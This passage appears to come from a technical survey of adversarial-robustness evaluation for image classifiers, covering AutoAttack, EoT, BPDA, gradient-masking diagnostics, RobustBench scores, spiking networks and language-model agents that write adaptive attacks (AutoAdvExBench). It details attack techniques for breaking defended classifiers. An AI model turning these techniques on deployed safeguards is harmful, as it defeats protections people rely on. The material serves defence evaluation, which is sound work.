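| WRN-82-12 (20/100) | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Adding EoT lowered every score for the defended systems by 1.3 to 4.9 percentage points. In the second row, the apparent gain from the preprocessor fell from 7.0 points to 2.1. Standard AutoAttack had overstated the robustness of these systems by at least the size of the drop, because the EoT scores are also upper bounds.

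The correction matters most for the largest model. Without EoT, it scores 74.32%, 0.6 points above the best earlier model without added processing (73.71%), but with EoT it scores 73.00%, 0.7 points below. The earlier model is deterministic, so it does not need EoT. RobustBench's documentation also lists another entry at 73.10%, which fits the claim of third place overall. Stalder and colleagues' model is still about half the size of the leading model, and they estimate that training it took about 35% as much computation.

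The last row also compares networks from two training runs. Stalder and colleagues took the 71.41% from an earlier paper, whose network was trained on 150 million artificial images, while theirs was trained on 50 million. Clean accuracy was 93.04% for the earlier network and 90.12% for the new one. They attribute most of this difference to the smaller amount of data and slight variations in training.

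Another experiment shows how much the choice of attack matters for the preprocessor. Stalder and colleagues compared a small network that used their best preprocessor with a similar network that used a fast form of adversarial training and no randomness. Under a ten-step attack, the two scored 47.3% and 48.1%. Under a 50-step attack that averaged two random draws at each step, the network with the preprocessor fell to 30.8% and the adversarially trained one to 40.3%. Averaging doesn't help against a network without randomness, so the adversarially trained network's drop of 7.8 points probably comes from the longer attack. The drop with the preprocessor was about twice as large, at 16.5 points. Two draws are also few for such strong noise, so a more thorough attack might lower the 30.8% further.

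The paper also introduces its own attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. The paper's justification is that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered image should equal the preprocessor's average output. With a bilateral filter, the two are only approximately equal, because the filter's weights depend on colour differences, which the noise changes; they would be exactly equal with a linear filter. TABPDA is a useful second test, but it does not replace EoT with many draws.

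With larger perturbations, the preprocessor's advantage was noticeably smaller under TABPDA than under other attacks. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the filter may mask gradients, even though it is smooth. After passing back through 100 rounds of filtering, a gradient can be non-zero and still be of little use to an attack. Some advantage remained under TABPDA, and they concluded that the preprocessor increases "the intrinsic robustness of the overall model". The comparison supports a claim about the whole system, but because the network with the preprocessor was also trained with it, the comparison does not separate what the network learned from what the noise and filter contribute at inference.

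The preprocessor may well help, since its advantage remained under every attack tried. But two people who ran different versions of AutoAttack on it would rank it differently on the leaderboard. The condition on randomness is meant to prevent this disagreement.

### Agents that write adaptive attacks

Defences that don't meet the conditions need adaptive attacks, which experts have to write by hand. If language-model agents could write them, a benchmark might be able to test any defence without a long wait for volunteers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how close agents were to doing this.

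The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers, 51 of which are research code from 46 papers. The other 24 come from a self-study course, whose teachers rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return versions of the images changed by no more than a set limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An attack succeeds if accuracy on the returned images is less than half the accuracy on the clean ones.

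In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 21% of those defences and 54% of the course exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exercises, with 75%, but broke only 13% of the research defences. The updated version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the ICML conference in July, included newer models:

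| Attacker | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

These models are well over a year old and much more capable ones have appeared since, so 37% is not a good estimate of what agents can do today. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

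Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks, which can be partly robust. Mądry and colleagues' network kept slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, so the attack would not count as a success. A leaderboard would also need to list robust accuracy instead of a verdict of broken or unbroken. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy that remains for each defence.

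An agent's successes are easy to check without knowing how it found them. A tester can confirm that the altered images stay within the budget and then run the defended system on them, several times if the system uses randomness. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the cause may be the agent rather than the defence. In the March results, no agent broke any of the 16 defences that used TensorFlow 1, an outdated programming library. The agents kept calling functions that this version did not have. A leaderboard that treated these failures as evidence of robustness would have ranked defences higher for using an outdated library.

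Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the published method fails, because some implementations may be simplified or use poor settings. Attacks on some of the defences had also already been published, and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers doubted that this had much effect at the time, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

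AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model, whereas an agent may try different things each time, and a newer agent may find errors that an older one missed. A benchmark could handle this by fixing the agent and its budget, and retesting every entry whenever the agent changes. The fees and running time would probably be manageable. In the March tests, model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and a full run over all 75 took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

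The harder requirement is to show that an agent rarely fails to find errors in a defence that has them. Researchers could measure this on defences that experts have broken, including randomised ones and ones that optimise at inference, provided that the agent had not seen the published attacks. An agent that reliably matched the experts' results would be a good candidate for the standard test that RobustBench's maintainers are waiting for. Agents can already contribute in a smaller way, because the maintainers welcome adaptive attacks on listed models and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each.

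## Running the standard test on a deterministic network

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to need no tuning. They found that many published scores were too high because researchers ran PGD with a poor step size or an unsuitable loss.

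### The four attacks

The first attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps, and the first ones are twice the size of the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. The algorithm checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not changed at that check.

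This attack uses the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss in training. The network gives each class i a score z_i, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p_y .$$

The gradient of this loss shrinks as p_y, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1. If p_y is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stops changing the input.

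The second attack runs the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_r-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Here z_r is the highest score of any wrong class, z_(1) is the highest score overall and z_(3) is the third-highest. The loss is negative when the predicted label is right, zero when the correct class ties with the highest-scoring wrong class, and positive when the predicted label is wrong.

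Suppose four classes have scores of 6, 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no predictions, because the classes stay in the same order.

| Scores | Probability of the runner-up | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.12 | −2/5 = −0.4 |
| 600, 400, 100, 0 | about 10^−87 | −200/500 = −0.4 |

The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use cannot hold a value as small as 10^−87, so the computer stores zero. Every term of the cross-entropy gradient is then zero. In the ratio, the factor of 100 appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the loss and its gradient stay the same.

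Networks can also have this problem without deliberate rescaling. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. The first attack lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With the ratio loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

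$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})} .$$

The denominator has to change because the original one would make the loss exactly −1, with zero gradient, whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are covered, but ImageNet has 999.

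The choice of loss matters more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy over 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD setting and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the untargeted ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It treats the border between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image. Under the l-infinity norm, the distance to that border is

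$$\frac{z_y-z_t}{\|\nabla_x(z_y-z_t)\|_1},$$

the gap between the two scores divided by the sum of the sizes of its slopes. With a gap of 0.6 and slopes that add up to 24, the distance is 0.025, or about 6.4 levels out of 255. A budget of 8/255 would allow that change. The real border is curved, so FAB moves to the estimated position, recomputes the slopes and tries again, for 100 steps against each of nine targets.

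The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps an alteration only if the network's scores move towards an error. It may query the network up to 5,000 times per image. On CIFAR-10 it usually finds fewer errors than the other three attacks, but it can succeed where they fail. A network by Xiao and colleagues classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. FAB alone didn't lower that figure, but Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.44%.

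### From 1,000 images to one score

The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Stage | Images tested | Errors found | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 900 | 280 | 620 |
| APGD, targeted ratio loss | 620 | 24 | 596 |
| Targeted FAB | 596 | 1 | 595 |
| Square Attack | 595 | 0 | 595 |

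The tester reports a robust accuracy of 59.5%, which is 595 of the original 1,000 images. The 100 images that the network misclassified without any attack also count as failures. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images reduces it to about one.

An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds, so accuracy under all four can be lower than under the strongest single attack. On one network by Wang and Zhang, accuracy was 33.61% under the targeted ratio loss, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under all four attacks together. Running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones doesn't change which images count as errors, and it reduces the computation needed for the slower attacks.

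Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, it gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

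### Where the scores stand

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD and scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. By 2021 the best AutoAttack score was 66.56%, which now ranks eleventh on RobustBench. The newest entries on that leaderboard date from 2024, so it omits a stronger network from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which Wu, Song and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025.

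| Network | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-94-16, first on the leaderboard | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, second | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Swin-L with MIMIR training, first | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Another Swin-L, second | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.92% | 59.56% |

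WideResNets are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The table leaves out Stalder and colleagues' noise-and-filter system because it uses randomness.

MeanSparse is an operation that developers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With it, the leading WideResNet scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But the score falls to 73.10% when an attacker uses BPDA to get gradients past the operation. That is lower than the 73.71% the network scores without MeanSparse, so these results are not evidence that the operation made it more robust.

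By contrast, an additional attack lowered the 2021 record holder's score only slightly, from 66.58% to 66.56%. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known score.

The ImageNet scores are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores because they are for half the budget and a task with 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues show ImageNet evaluations on 5,000 images in their documentation. With that sample, the difference between the top two networks' scores amounts to six images. Bunzel's 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models average 46.69% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy averages 8.52 points lower than that of ordinary networks with matching architectures.

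### What raised the scores

Synthetic training data improved accuracy substantially. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and an adversarially trained network can overfit to them. Developers now add millions of images from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Trained on real images alone, it correctly classified 56.85% of attacked images and 77.16% of clean ones. When 90% of the training images were generated, those figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%.

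The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a 2021 WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million synthetic images scores 63.38%. A 2023 network with the same architecture, trained on 20 million images from a better generator, scores 67.31%. Other training settings may also have differed between the two papers, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the effect more systematically in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted a formula to the loss:

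$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. Poorer images raise both B and E, so adding more of them can't remove all of the harm they cause.

The fit also suggested that earlier developers had made their networks too large and trained them on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this by training a network with 79 million parameters on the same computing budget as an earlier record holder with 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. They reached their record of 73.71% with a bigger budget and 300 million synthetic images.

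Architecture contributed less to the latest CIFAR-10 record than the title of Wu and colleagues' paper might suggest. The best WideResNet they compared against scored 71.07%.

| Transformer | Passes through the training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2, a larger version | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

At equal training length, the smaller transformer was only 0.24 points ahead of that WideResNet, although it had about a third as many parameters. Most of the 3.9-point gain came from a larger network and five times as much training. Nobody in this comparison trained a WideResNet for 10,000 passes, and doing so might reduce the transformer's lead.

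### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training data. To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

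By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of them, the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors, nearly three quarters of the total, are on images that people could still recognise. Invalid images can explain why no network will reach 100% on this test, but they account for only a minority of the best networks' current errors.

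The human score of about 90% is also a rough estimate. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. As Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, the score also doesn't measure how people would do against changes meant to fool people, because AutoAttack generated the changes to fool the network. The predicted ceiling is extrapolated from a single type of network, and its close match with the human score could be partly luck.

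They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This would be hard to do just once for all networks, because the attack produces different images for each one. Gaziv and colleagues found earlier that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones do, so the number of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

Similar scores would not prove that networks and people see images in the same way. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used robust ImageNet classifiers to generate test images and evaluated 17 other robust models from RobustBench. The paper concludes that a network can resist attacks without categorising images as people do.

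### Other norms, larger changes and bad weather

A robust accuracy applies to one norm and one budget. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for l2 changes of up to 0.5. The best network there scores 84.97%, and Wu and colleagues report 86.06%. These networks were trained for the l2 test and are different from the l-infinity leaders. How well l-infinity training carries over to other norms depends partly on architecture. Singh, Croce and Hein found in 2023 that it carried over better to l1 and l2 changes when an ImageNet network began with convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches.

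Accuracy can also fall steeply as the budget grows. Croce and Hein tested a network by Grathwohl and colleagues that kept 42.55% accuracy at 4/255 but only 6.36% at 8/255. A score at 8/255 gives no guarantee about accuracy at 10/255. It also does not cover small rotations, which can change many pixel values by far more than eight levels without making the picture harder to recognise.

Fog, blur and other natural corruptions need a separate test, with no attacker and a score averaged over types and levels of damage. In an example from Croce and colleagues' documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images with the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all corruptions, however, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10, where the 2021 record holder scores 82.82% and the ordinary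 network 73.46%. The ImageNet table shows no such gain. Its one l-infinity-trained network scores 36.09%, and an ordinary ResNet-50, with a somewhat different architecture, scores 39.48%.

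## Checking whether a good score comes from masked gradients

A network can meet all of RobustBench's conditions and still have gradients that mislead an attack. Its AutoAttack score may then be far above its real robust accuracy. Testers check for this by comparing several attacks on the same network, because some combinations of results are impossible or very unlikely if the attacks are working properly.

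### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five such results in their study of obfuscated gradients.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack finds more errors than an iterative one | The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. |
| A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information, and the gradients as well. |
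| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class. |
| Random search finds errors where a gradient attack finds none | Useful gradients should lead to errors more reliably than 100,000 random guesses. |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, and many more. |

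The earlier one-pixel example, in which a defence rounds 114 to 112, would show the fourth sign. PGD never moves the pixel, but at least 2 of the 17 permitted values, 121 and 122, cause an error, so a few dozen random draws would almost certainly include one. Random search is much weaker on a real image, so a success there is an even stronger sign of masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case of masking.

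### AutoAttack's warning and the network behind it

AutoAttack checks for the second sign automatically, using a warning that Croce and colleagues added because of a single network. The warning appears if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. In a test on 1,000 images, three extra errors are enough to trigger it.

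Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed their network to have unusable gradients. They replaced the network's ReLU units with a rule that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces 5.0, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.0. The next layer receives 5.0, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the next layer receives 5.0, 0, 3.02 and 0. A value of about 3 now passes through a different set of weights, so the output jumps. The gradient describes the network only as far as the next jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost always crosses a jump.

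They also argued that BPDA would fail because an attacker would need a smooth approximation of the rule in every layer, and the errors would accumulate across layers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) chose the network as a test case because a defence that succeeded through masking alone would contradict the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw.

The network meets RobustBench's three conditions. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack had found most of the errors but still overestimated robust accuracy by more than a factor of two.

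An attacker can also break this kind of network by averaging gradients. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, averaged them across 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps without needing a stand-in for the layers. Together with more steps and a corrected version of PGD, this cut the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 67% to 9%.

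Pintor and colleagues also criticised AutoAttack's warning because it appears only if Square Attack succeeds, and finding errors without gradients is difficult and slow. A missing warning may therefore mean only that attacks with and without gradients both failed.

### A defence that passed the checklist

Many researchers came to treat the five signs as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used them in this way, and chose one of the defences as a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, which Rakin and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds random noise inside the network:

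$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here v_i is a weight or an internal value, σ matches the spread of the values in that layer, and the network learns the noise level α_i during adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues had reported none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 5 draws for DeiT-S, a transformer. The ResNet-50 results are for 100 ImageNet classes and the DeiT-S results are for all 1,000. In these examples, the noise is on the weights, and each layer has one learned noise level.

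| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise tested, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD but lowered it under PGD with EOT, compared with the plain network. The noise made errors harder for ordinary PGD to find, but also slightly more common.

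The counterexample is limited because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defence shows none of the signs. The defence is also randomised, so RobustBench would have excluded it, and a careful tester would have used EOT anyway. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that even this may not reveal every case of masked gradients.

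### Planting an error for the attack to find

The five signs depend on another attack doing better than the one under suspicion. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct check, which is to alter the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then test whether the attack finds it.

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
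2. Run all these points through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in the other. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack from the clean image, and record whether it reaches the second class without exceeding the budget.

The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that misleads the attack still does. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues required at least 0.95. They also measured how often random guessing succeeds with about the same number of queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy for a high score to show that the attack is effective.

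Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which turned out to be much weaker than their designers had reported. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. Against a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken, the attack found the planted error on only 4% of images. Some layers of the network rescale their values using running averages, and a mistake in the code let these averages keep updating, so the network changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted error, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

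The planted-error test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the researchers used a sound attack but set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this because the altered network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing already succeeded more than 75% of the time.

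A tester can make the test harder by moving the border between the two classes closer to the planted points. When this was done on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD and Auto-PGD found fewer of the planted errors, while FAB still found them all. Against the real defence, PGD reduced accuracy to 32.32%, Auto-PGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%, so the test had correctly identified the strongest attack. But if the test is too hard, even a good attack may fail it, because a planted error can be harder to find than the defence's real ones. Four of the improved attacks in the study failed the test but still broke the defences.

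### Diagnosing a failed attack

A low test score shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor and colleagues wrote software that monitors the attack for six problems, each with a suggested fix.

| What the software detects | Suggested fix |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use a smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
| The loss varies by 10% or more on average among 100 points very close to the image | Average the gradients (EOT) |
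| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that was not one | Return the best image found |
| The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

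The third problem was that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image instead of the best one. The sixth problem is the third warning sign listed earlier.

Pintor and colleagues applied the fixes to seven defences that had originally scored between 32% and 95%, and none scored above 9% afterwards. As a control, they ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and the software detected no problems with either.

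They also tested six newer models from RobustBench and other public sources with Auto-PGD. Even with no limit on how much it could change the image, the attack failed on two to five of ten sample images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They called all six evaluations unreliable, which is a fair description of the attack, because it should never fail when the change is unlimited. But they did not report a stronger attack that lowered the models' scores at 8/255, so the result doesn't show that those scores were too high.

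### A smooth front end that masks gradients

Most known cases of masking have an obvious cause, such as rounding, noise or a very long computation. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found strong masking in a system with none of these. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser consists of smooth or nearly smooth layers and has a skip connection, a path that carries the input past the other layers to the output. Developers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow.

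Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier's weights and trained only the front end, using adversarial training with a very low learning rate, around 10^−6, for at most one pass through the data. This masked the gradients every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The last column is for a system that picks one of three such models at random each time it computes a prediction or a gradient.

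| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end | Random choice of three with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75% | 70% (including Square Attack) |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from outputs | 3% | 5% | 64% |
| BPDA | not run | 0% | 3% |

Boytsov and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to show that the front end was masking gradients. The front end returns almost the same image that it receives, so they skipped it on the backward pass and used the classifier's own gradient.

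A preprocessing front end can leave an image almost unchanged and still give an attack a misleading gradient. It can be written as g(x) = x + r(x), where r is a small correction. Its slope is 1 + r′(x), and r′ can be large even when r is tiny. For a single pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale, the correction r(x) = 0.001 sin(10,000x) never changes the value by more than about a quarter of one colour level. But the slope of g swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so it would move in the wrong direction nearly half the time.

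Boytsov and colleagues did not establish that their front ends work in this way. They checked the gradients of one larger network and found none that were infinite or undefined, and only a modest share close to zero. The gradients had more extreme values with the front end than without it, by a factor of 10 to 100. This is consistent with a correction with steep slopes but does not prove that the front end produces one.

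The single models meet RobustBench's three conditions because their gradients look usable and they use no randomness or search at inference. The full AutoAttack exposes the single model in the table, since Square Attack reduces its accuracy to 1%. AutoAttack is less effective when the classifier behind the front end was adversarially trained. With a classifier trained at 2/255 and attacked at 8/255, the gradient attacks lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%. Square Attack lowered it to 41.0%, a drop far above the 0.2 points that trigger the warning. But when Boytsov and colleagues computed adversarial images on the classifier alone and passed them through the front end, accuracy was 15.2%.

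That last attack is blind, but it gave by far the lowest accuracy because the front end barely changes the images. The system's informed-attack accuracy is therefore at most 15.2%, even though the gradient attacks gave higher figures.

The paper's most striking score, 90.8%, came from a defence that chooses randomly among three such models, and the blind attack reduced it to 18.2%. RobustBench excludes this version because it is random. Someone running AutoAttack privately gets an easily missed warning and a suggestion to use the version for randomised models, which leaves out Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back, but it barely helped, because it relies on comparing scores, which now come from randomly chosen models.

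Random choice alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. When the choice was among three different adversarially trained networks without front ends, AutoAttack gave scores slightly below the average of the networks' individual scores under PGD. The inflated result came from combining randomness with gradient masking.

### Are spiking networks inherently robust?

Some researchers attribute robustness to a type of network instead of a defence. In spiking neural networks, which imitate brain cells, each unit adds up its input over several time steps and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, found that such networks kept higher accuracy under gradient attacks than conventional ones. They attributed this to converting pixel values into random pulses and to the "leak", the gradual loss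 of each unit's stored total. *MPD-SGR* (2025) still describes spiking networks as more resilient to perturbations.

A spiking neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't, so the slope of its output is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Developers train spiking networks with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the missing slope with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. Attackers often reuse the same bump, and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make a network seem more robust than it is. A narrow bump leaves most units with a slope near zero, and widening it gives every unit a slope but makes the slopes less accurate.

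Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the bump for each unit, time step and image during the attack. In simplified form, its sharpness is

$$\alpha=\frac{\omega}{\text{running average of }|u|},$$

where u is the distance between the unit's total and its threshold, and ω is a constant that the tester tunes. Units close to the threshold get a narrow bump and distant ones a wide bump. The researchers also wrote a version of PGD that takes smaller steps where the gradient keeps fluctuating. The table gives attack success rates on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

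| Spiking network | Auto-PGD with the training surrogate | New surrogate and new PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard leaky units | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| Units without leak | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| Leaky units, trained to have sparse gradients | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| Parallel spiking units | 78.5% | 98.6% |
| Leaky units, random pulse input | 59.6% | 62.8% |

Parallel spiking units, a newer design without the usual threshold and reset, had looked about as robust as the others but turned out to have almost no robustness. The leak made only a small difference. The results for random pulse input fit Sharmin and colleagues' claim better, since no attack in the comparison succeeded on more than 63.6% of images. But those attacks ran for 50 steps instead of 100 and had to average over random draws, so they may have been weaker.

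*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) attributes the resilience of some spiking networks to sparse gradients, and argues from the size of the gradients that they are not masked. But it traces part of the sparsity to the surrogate, which an attacker can replace. Boytsov and colleagues' front end also shows that gradients can look normal in size and still be useless. *MPD-SGR* trains units to stay away from the region where the surrogate's slope is nonzero. This could make pulses harder to flip, but it would also weaken any attack that uses the same surrogate, so the method needs to be tested against an attack that uses a different one.

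Wang and colleagues did not test a conventional network the same way, so their results don't show whether spiking offers any advantage. The attack's 88.4% success rate means the standard spiking network has a robust accuracy of at most 12%. Mądry and colleagues' conventional network, trained in a similar way and tested at the same budget, scores 44% under AutoAttack.

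## Testing a network behind a fixed preprocessing step

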